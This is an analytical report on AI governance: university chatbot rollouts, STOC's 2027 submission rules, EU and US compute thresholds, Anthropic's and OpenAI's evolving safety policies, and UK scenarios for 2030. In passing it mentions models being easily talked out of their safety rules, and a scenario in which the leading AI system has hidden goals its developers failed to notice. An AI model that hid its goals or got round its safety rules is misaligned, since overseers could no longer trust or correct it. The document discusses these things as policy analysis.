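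School phone bans show that an institution can restrict a habit that nearly everyone has. Most teenagers already had smartphones when schools began to ban them, so the argument that students will use AI anyway applied to phones too. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (Goodyear et al., 2025) compared 30 English schools. Pupils at schools with strict rules used their phones less during the school day, but there was no clear difference in total use. The study did not assign the rules at random, so other differences between the schools may have contributed. Still, the result is consistent with a school's ability to control phone use on its own premises but not elsewhere.

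Chatbots are harder for a university to keep out than phones are for a school, because students can use a chatbot at home and hand in the result. A university that bans AI can expect to keep it out of supervised exams but not homework. It can also decline to pay for AI, but the CSU figures suggest that this alone would reduce student use only a little.

### What a grade or a publication should prove

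CSU bought the tool for everyone but left professors to decide what students could do with it. In the survey, 6% of faculty required AI, 19% encouraged it, 22% discouraged it and 18% forbade it, while most of the rest were neutral. Much of the harm from this inconsistency fell on students. Their association describes professors who relied on faulty AI detectors and accused dozens of students at once, which delayed some students' graduation.

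The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, made a similar adoption forecast and focused on assessment. Its programme committee of 99 researchers explains the 2027 rules in *Explaining the New Policies*. The committee says AI now makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. It expected to receive more papers than it could discuss properly, including more mediocre ones, and to see talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. After what it calls intense debates, the committee voted to let everyone use AI and to change the conditions for submitting.

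| Rule for 2027 | Committee's reason | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Keeps the number of papers manageable | Students lose out if their adviser has reached the limit |
| Named authors | Authors should stand behind their work | Reviewers may favour well-known names |
| Public submissions | Authors send finished work, and reviewers can use AI on it without breaching confidentiality | Authors lose time to extend a result before rivals see it |
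| A 20–30 minute video by an author | Checks that authors understand and can present the result | Non-native speakers of English may do worse |

*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, raises all of these drawbacks except the one about well-known names, though it mostly supports the rules. Its concern about language deserves more weight than the committee's explanation suggests. The committee calls the paper the main thing under review, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper solely for a poor talk, without considering its technical merits.

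STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. In November 2026, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers, slightly above that range. Reviewers may receive fewer, because any paper without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn.

Nobody can tell how many papers would have arrived without the rules, but the five-paper limit only weakly restrains the total. It does not cap the number of authors, so 333 people working alone could submit 1,665 papers without breaking it. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. That rule more directly addresses the STOC committee's concern about authors who do not know the community's standards, but it also turns away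 a newcomer's second good paper.

Permitting AI probably did not cause much of the growth in STOC's submissions. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had already risen by 50% and 66%, and ICLR's had tripled to 60,000. The rules may have had more effect on reviewers' use of AI, since the committee made papers public partly so that reviewers could use it. At 25 minutes each, the videos for 1,665 papers would total nearly 700 hours. Reviewers do not have to watch them, and a committee with twice as many papers to judge will be tempted to rely on AI for more of the work.

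### Hiring on three papers

Conference limits do not remove researchers' reasons for writing many papers. A group of theory faculty proposes to change those reasons through hiring. Their statement, quoted in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), asks hiring committees to consider any number of works from before July 2026 but at most three later ones, chosen by the candidate. Committees would also test how thoroughly candidates understand this work, for example in a blackboard talk.

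If departments followed the proposal, a fourth recent paper would not help a candidate, so candidates would have less reason to produce one with AI. This would reduce one kind of AI use without anyone having to detect it. Detection is difficult because, as Fortnow points out, people will word their AI disclosures carefully once employers judge them on what they disclose. Candidates could still use AI to improve their best three papers.

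A department could judge applicants on a few chosen papers without believing any forecast about AI. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European employers and funding bodies already do this, and that every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers. The cut-off date is harder to defend, because someone with ten papers from before July 2026 can submit all ten plus three later ones, while a student who began research that summer can submit only three. The two may compete for the same jobs for years.

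The committee also has to read the papers. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked each candidate for a single paper and was not sure his colleagues always read it.

### Who answers for harm

Under STOC's call for papers, every listed author must be human, and authors are fully responsible for a paper's contents, however much of the work AI did. This rule is workable because the likely harm is a wrong or badly explained proof, and its authors chose to submit it.

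CSU has a harder problem, because a tool it supplied can harm students. The student association asked how CSU would protect students who tell the chatbot about mental-health problems and receive unsafe replies, and who would be liable for misuse. One professor, citing lawsuits that link ChatGPT to suicide, told EdSource that CSU may have put itself in an "ambiguous legal position". Lincoln argues that CSU implies the chatbot is safe by providing it. Taiyo Inoue, who teaches mathematics at the system's maritime campus, replies that such dangers are a reason for faculty and universities to get involved.

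CSU endorsed ChatGPT by buying it, so it cannot justify the purchase just by saying that students would have used it anyway, even if the purchase may have exposed few of them to a new danger. The purchase also gave CSU bargaining power that a student with a free account does not have. As a customer paying $13 million a year, CSU can ask for reports of harmful incidents, limits on data collection and a right to leave early.

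The California bill, AB 2392, would make universities use some of that power. As amended in April 2026, it would require CSU and the state's community colleges to train people before they use an AI system their institution has bought. A working group would write purchasing standards on safety monitoring, incident reporting and flattery by chatbots, with recommendations due by January 2028. From January 2027 until the working group adopts those standards, CSU would have to report to the legislature before signing any new AI contract. CSU signed its renewal in May 2026, and its San Bernardino campus says that contract runs until July 2029.

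## Rules that start when AI crosses a threshold

AB 2392 sets calendar deadlines that apply however much chatbots change in the meantime. If lawmakers or companies instead agree on a threshold that triggers a rule, they don't have to agree on a date. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can accept the same rule, and the second person may accept it more readily because it seems unlikely to burden anyone soon.

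But measuring the condition takes time, so planners may not learn that it holds until after a delay (*d*). They can then wait for the trigger only if the time between trigger and harm (*w*) is at least the time needed to build a response (*b*) plus *d*. If they can see the condition coming, *d* is negative and they gain time.

### The European Union's compute line

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The legal test is whether its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. There was no agreed way to measure that, so legislators added a presumption that a model meets the test if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

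A developer can estimate this figure before training starts. For most language models it is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

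6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 3.6 times the EU's limit. With the same amount of text, a developer would reach the limit at about 111 billion parameters.

Compute works well as a legal trigger because it gives this early warning and because it is expensive, so the rule doesn't apply to most universities and small firms. The limit was also just below the compute used to train the best models of its time. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists outside estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5.

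A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

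### How many models will cross it

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, with a 5% chance of more than 306. Its growth rates imply a median of about 45 at the end of 2025 and 77 at the end of 2026. For the end of 2024, its forecasting model gives 23, and Epoch AI had counted 24. This agreement is a weak test of the forecast because Kumar and Manning had set the size of the largest 2024 model to match Epoch's data.

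More recent counts are unreliable. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) relays a count of more than 30 for May 2026, but the same site also gives 12. If 30 is about right, the median forecast was too high. The count is uncertain because most developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

However, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April for the news service MLex that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. A rule meant for a handful of leading models would then cover many that are no longer near the frontier.

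The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. According to MLex, experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also support a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 on an update, but by April 2026 it had not committed to one, even though an update needed no new law.

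Raising the limit tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would gain the Commission only about two years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, about as many as they expect above 10^25 at the end of 2026.

### What training compute misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose they need a third as much each year as the year before, a rate that Anthropic uses as an illustration in its safety policy. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, or one twenty-seventh of the legal threshold. Raising the threshold would remove more unremarkable models from the list, but it would also widen this gap.

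Developers can also improve a finished model by using more computation when it runs. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, or have it try a problem many times and pick the best attempt. This computation doesn't count toward the training total, so a model can stay on the same side of the threshold yet behave very differently depending on how much computation its owner uses for each question.

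Smaller models can also be risky. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Yet tests by a US government centre indicated that they were far easier to hijack or talk out of their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

These objections are strongest against a law that relies on compute alone. The EU can designate a small model that turns out to be dangerous, but only after somebody notices the danger, so it loses the early warning that made compute attractive as a threshold.

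### Two American limits at 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the US threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times Europe's. Developers above it had to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. California adopted the same figure in SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI.

| | EU AI Act | US executive order | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
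| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Report training plans and test results | Report critical incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework |
| Who can change the limit | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | The Secretary of Commerce | The state legislature |
| Status | In force | Revoked in January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

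The order's limit was the easiest of the three to adjust, and the order was also the easiest to abolish. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, so nobody found out whether the Commerce Department would have kept the limit up to date.

California has the opposite problem, because only the legislature can change who SB 53 covers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). An earlier draft let the state's attorney general do so, but legislators replaced that power with advice from the Department of Technology, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, with more to follow every year (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A bill introduced in response to the first recommendations would normally take effect in January 2028.

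It is reasonable for elected legislators to decide whom a law covers, particularly when each violation can cost a company up to $1 million. But this means using a yearly procedure to maintain a threshold whose meaning may change by a factor of three in that year.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

A company can test what its models do, so it can tie its safeguards directly to capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, does this through a series of "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to move to a stricter level of protection. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it could not yet tell what such models would need.

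Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who developed the idea with METR, explains that one purpose was to create urgency, since engineers will hurry to build safeguards if their company can't launch without them.

Anthropic soon found that some of its original triggers were badly chosen. In October 2024 it decided that an early threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and survive on their own did not justify ASL-3, and turned it into a checkpoint for further tests. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Anthropic (2026) lists its lapses from the policy's first year: one set of evaluations was three days late, some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance,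 and one domain lacked tests designed to show the safety margin that the policy required.

### The trigger that worked

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The main new protections were classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help someone build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened security around the models.

Anthropic did this without having established that any model had crossed the threshold. Its account of the policy's first two and a half years describes a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models become available before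 such studies finish.

Since 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough *below* a threshold. If the policy had instead required proof that a model was above the threshold, Anthropic could have kept weaker protection in place while it waited for the laboratory results. A trigger of the form "we can no longer rule it out" has a much shorter *d* but causes some false alarms.

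In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to cover. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic was using it to loosen its own obligations just as they were about to take effect.

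### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and withdrew the central promise. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

Its main reason was competition. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to reach the highest levels alone. It cited a RAND report that calls the top standard of security for AI models, meant to withstand the most capable states, "currently not possible". It had hoped that governments would step in by this stage, but they had moved slowly.

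Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* mostly accepts this defence, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

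Both points seem right to me as a matter of incentives, yet the rewrite differs from the changes of 2024.

In 2024 Anthropic dropped a threshold because it learned that the capability was less dangerous than it had thought. In 2026 it dropped a promise because keeping it would be too hard while rivals carried on.

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay development depends on those rivals. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety, and Anthropic's own protection is worse. Neither condition holds in a close race with at least one careless competitor.

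### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The threshold that makes a model "highly capable" concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic has had more trouble defining it than any other.

| Date | Anthropic's change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Splits it in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
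| February 2026 | Describes the acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| April 2026 | Specifies that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI |

There are now two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if the normal rate was a ninefold gain a year in "effective" scale, which combines more compute with better methods, the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

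In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, but it added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain instead of 81-fold, a difference nobody could measure reliably.

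METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but concludes that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. After reading METR's later assessment of the company, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed it.

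Anthropic had last changed the definition on 8 July, a week before the date METR asked about. The change has a sensible rationale, since the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. Even so, a company that redefines a threshold when it may be days from crossing it, or may already have crossed it, will have trouble convincing outsiders that the timing was innocent.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

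Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the documents for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, but that it was uncertain about this.

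The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". That wording makes sense for a process that may compound. By the time tests show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is months old, and Anthropic admitted in the same filings that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. Reporting adds delay. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and each covers the situation up to 30 days before publication. A crossing just after one cut-off date could therefore go unreported for about seven months, unless the company noticed it sooner and published a separate analysis.

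A trigger that people can meet by expecting to cross a threshold is still partly a forecast, and the forecaster also decides what follows from it. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic says it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and if so, any trigger of this kind will be difficult to check, because the public needs evidence that would also help competitors.

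The declaration changed less than one might expect, because Anthropic had already finished some of what its policy plans for this threshold. The policy lists ambitious security research, comprehensive records of the company's AI development, deeper checks of its models' behaviour, and an internal team better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. In February it had also set a target date for the internal team goal, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met that goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of waiting for the trigger, as a planner should when *b* is long.

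The policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. It is unclear whether this requirement has taken effect, because Anthropic has declared the threshold met without saying that any particular model meets it. METR has been reviewing the reports anyway, and not always favourably. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

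Anthropic's list for this threshold does not include a pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced on 30 November that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The policy leaves Anthropic free both to pause releases and to resume them.

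### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI has a similar system. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Anthropic had done much the same with ASL-3 two months before.

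Before adopting the framework, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

OpenAI attached conditions to this exception in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are worthwhile, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the new attention to misbehaving models inside the company, but objects that the document "isn't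 much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards never specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

The argument for such a clause is that one company's restraint achieves little if another company already sells the same capability. But OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if one rival does, and Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety only if all of them are careful, so a single reckless developer could release both companies from their strictest obligations.

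A law can prevent some of this. In the 2025 rewrite, OpenAI took out of its framework the risk that its models could manipulate people, and covered it in its terms of service instead. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. This document has risk tiers for four dangers, including harmful manipulation.

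### Who should be able to move the line

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a risk adequately. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. The company can publish a new rule on the day it takes effect. As checks on these decisions, at least 200 employees see the full risk reports, staff can report violations anonymously, and the trust has to approve outside reviewers. But the people who would lose revenue from a delay still largely decide whether a delay is due.

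In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) expects laboratories to move or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it has not. A sensible person would do roughly the same without any policy. The blogger would still like companies to honour thresholds that seem mistaken, because a commitment is of little use if it binds a company only when the company already agrees with it.

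There are good reasons to let companies revise their thresholds. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were mostly chatbots, and some of its guesses about danger were wrong. If it had kept the threshold for self-copying AI, it would have spent effort on protection it no longer thought necessary, and its staff might have taken the rest of the policy less seriously. Europe, by contrast, still has a threshold from 2023 that experts and governments want to change. Even while Anthropic's policy was changing, it led the company to build classifiers that it might otherwise have postponed, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such documents.

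These are reasons to let somebody revise a threshold, but they don't establish who should. A company could accept a rule that lets it tighten a threshold at once but requires it to give, say, six months' notice and get the consent of a body with no stake in its sales before loosening one. Such a rule would still have let Anthropic correct its early mistakes, but it would have slowed the February rewrite and prevented any last-minute change in July that made the threshold harder to meet.

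Regulators could also use compute to decide which developers must submit to testing, and the test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but it is a reasonable trigger for testing because developers know it in advance and can't easily dispute it. An outside evaluator would declare the test results, and the developer would have to show that the model is still below the capability threshold. The EU already has much of the compute-based part in place. For the capability-based part, evaluators would need the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic, and permission to publish more of what they find.

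## The UK government's five AI scenarios for 2030

Thresholds in laws and company policies set out when to act on dangers that someone has already foreseen. Governments also need to know whether their ordinary plans, such as a training scheme or a tax, would still work after changes in AI that no threshold covers, and British officials use scenarios to check this. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade. The office, headed by the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the science and technology department. It asks departments to test their policies against the scenarios and stresses that they are not predictions.

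### Six uncertainties and five futures

The office chose six factors that will strongly influence the future of AI but that nobody can predict with confidence. It then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each factor.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
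| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each scale covers the plausible range for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than today's. A high score can be good or bad. A 5 for security means AI mostly acts as intended, while a 5 for labour displacement means it replaces large numbers of workers. The scores are also rough. The report's main text gives Slow Burn a 3 for access, but an annex gives it a 2.

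In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, AI causes little disruption because people give it limited freedom to act. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best commercial ones, which spreads the benefits but also helps attackers. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, and their wages rise. In Transformation Economy, firms automate these jobs, only half of the workers they replace find new work, and much of the profit goes abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system has hidden goals that its developers failed to notice.

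The two middle scenarios have the same capability score but differ in jobs and tax revenue, so a capability forecast alone is not enough to judge whether a policy will work. Suppose a ministry plans to pay for retraining out of income tax. In Augmented Growth, there are new jobs to train for, and rising wages help to pay for the scheme. In Transformation Economy, the scheme fails because there are too few jobs to train for, and income tax receipts fall just as welfare spending rises.

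The scenarios' range of speeds looks narrow at the fast end. The office reports that METR's 50% time horizon grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In the two middle scenarios, AI can complete tasks by 2030 that would take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours, just under four doublings from 12 hours. The office's figures imply a doubling about every three months, but even at the seven-month pace it also cites, the time horizon for software tasks would reach a working month by spring 2028.

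The scenarios require AI to do a wider range of work more reliably, so 2030 may still be a reasonable date for them. The Take-Off scenario is harder to defend as the extreme case because it has AI overtaking experts from 2029, while Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that this happens before 2028. A department that wants a demanding test of its plans may need a sixth scenario, set in 2027.

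### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science developed its method in 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts, for an earlier set of scenarios. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team listed 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five. It then gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, such as mostly open or mostly controlled access to AI, which made 32 possible combinations.

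Next, the team checked the 40 possible pairs of outcomes across the five uncertainties and ruled out those that could not plausibly occur together. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way. After this step, 13 combinations remained. Experts then voted for five that they found diverse and interesting enough, not necessarily the five most likely. Finally, the team wrote the stories and replaced extreme scores with more moderate ones where that made sense.

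For the 2026 set, the office kept this method but separated labour displacement from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would allow 64 combinations, but the set has only five scenarios. Four are rewritten versions of old ones. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

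A few judgements about which developments occur together therefore determine which scenarios officials see. The 2026 set has no scenario in which AI is very capable but few people use it. The office acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more use, and that laws, habits or limited access could prevent this. The 2023 set did include such a scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, with a 5 for capability and a 2 for use, but the office merged it into Take-Off, which has a 4 for adoption. The older scenario would be more useful to a hospital planner, because the use of AI in radiology has lagged behind its capability for years.

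### How the 2023 scenarios have aged

The 2023 scenarios have no probabilities attached, so nobody can score them as forecasts, and they run to 2030. Readers can still check whether the set covered the direction events have taken so far.

| 2023 scenario | What it described | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open-source models cause accidents and misuse | Open models were about three months behind closed ones |
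| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Firms automate jobs with capable but narrow systems | General-purpose systems spread instead, with limited evidence of job losses |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some of them built for crime | Misuse had grown, but a few companies still led |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very general AI enters the economy before anyone can fully evaluate it | Evaluation was falling behind, but only about a quarter of UK firms used AI |
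| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than hoped and investors lose interest | The largest technology firms had more than doubled their investment |

Of the five scenarios, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" looks closest to what has happened so far, and "AI Disappoints" looks furthest from it. The office now says that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the most advanced capabilities take longer to arrive.

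The office's background expectations have held up well. It expected a few companies to stay at or near the frontier. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025), a companion paper with evidence from October 2023, said open-source models behind the frontier would "almost certainly improve". However, the companies near the frontier now include China's DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

The low end of the capability scale proved much less accurate. In 2023 the office described its low extreme for 2030 as AI limited to "call and response", with a person overseeing it. By June 2026 it was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. A department that used the low extreme as its cautious case would have tested its plans against a future that events had already ruled out. The office had warned that parts of the set could soon become outdated, but it did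 not publish the scenarios until April 2025, about a year and a half after it drew them up for an AI summit.

Slow Burn, the new low extreme, is becoming outdated faster. It describes AI that supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Three months after the office published it, OpenAI released its AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer, and progress in other fields could still be slow. But officials should correct the claim about breakthroughs before they rely on the scenario.

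### What departments have done with the scenarios

The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used the scenarios and keep asking for them. Thirteen departments and other government bodies took part in workshops for the 2026 set, but this does not show that any of them changed a policy because of the scenarios. The office describes only one department's use in detail, that of the Department of Health and Social Care.

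Health officials adapted three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them further into the future. They examined what each would mean for patients, staff, fairness, and the health and care systems. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, and used the answers to revise the scenarios. The office presents this as a way to stress-test current strategies, but it names no strategy that the department changed as a result.

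The department dropped both of the slow scenarios. It reasoned that advanced AI will exist anyway, so the health service has to decide how to deploy and govern it. That forecast may be sensible, but dropping the slow scenarios makes the test easier for any plan that needs AI to keep improving. A health service about to sign a long contract for computing capacity would want to know what happens if progress stalls.

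The Environment Agency's *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a narrower exercise, which used the science office's scenarios for wireless technology in 2030. The agency had listed its plans, such as collecting real-time data from networked sensors, and then assessed how well each would hold up in different futures to help decide which to put first. This kind of test is more likely to change a decision because it starts with specific plans that can fail.

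### Leaving out probabilities and the British response

The office excluded estimates of likelihood from the scope of its report, and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Including them could also distort planning, since officials might ignore Take-Off if it were given a 5% chance, or plan only for Augmented Growth if it were given 50%. Departments might also spend their workshops arguing about percentages that forecasters revise every few months.

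A forecaster also couldn't sensibly divide 100% among the five scenarios, because they overlap and the office expects the real future to contain elements of each. But the office groups them by whether progress in capability has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. A forecaster could put a probability on each of these three outcomes, much as Karger and colleagues asked economists to do for three speeds of progress. Without any probabilities, a stress test can show where a plan fails, but not whether the failure is likely enough to justify the expense of preventing it.

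The scenarios also leave out new UK government policies. If Transformation Economy already included a new British benefit for displaced workers, an official could not use it to find out how much difference such a benefit would make. The omission probably also spares civil servants from guessing in public what future ministers will do.

In these scenarios, Britain lets serious problems develop for four years without responding, which the office called implausible in 2023. The unemployment in such a scenario depends on the government's inaction as well as on AI, but readers can easily take it as a prediction about AI alone.

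The office also applies the rule unevenly. Foreign governments act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, the United States takes control of access to the best systems. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, agree on safety standards, and AI transforms public services that the British state largely runs. The most favourable scenario therefore includes some British policy, while the others mostly leave it out. An official who compares them could attribute the effects of good policy to luck.

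To counter this, the office suggests a second exercise, backcasting, in which officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. It also tells them to ask whether their own proposal makes a scenario more likely. Both are useful, but a department that runs only the stress test will do neither.

### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose a government has to decide whether to build a large retraining system now, wait, or stage the work by hiring a core staff now and expanding later. The figures in this example are invented and cover both spending and the harm done if too few people get training.

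| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Wait | 0 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Stage the work | 2 | 7 | 13 | 5 |

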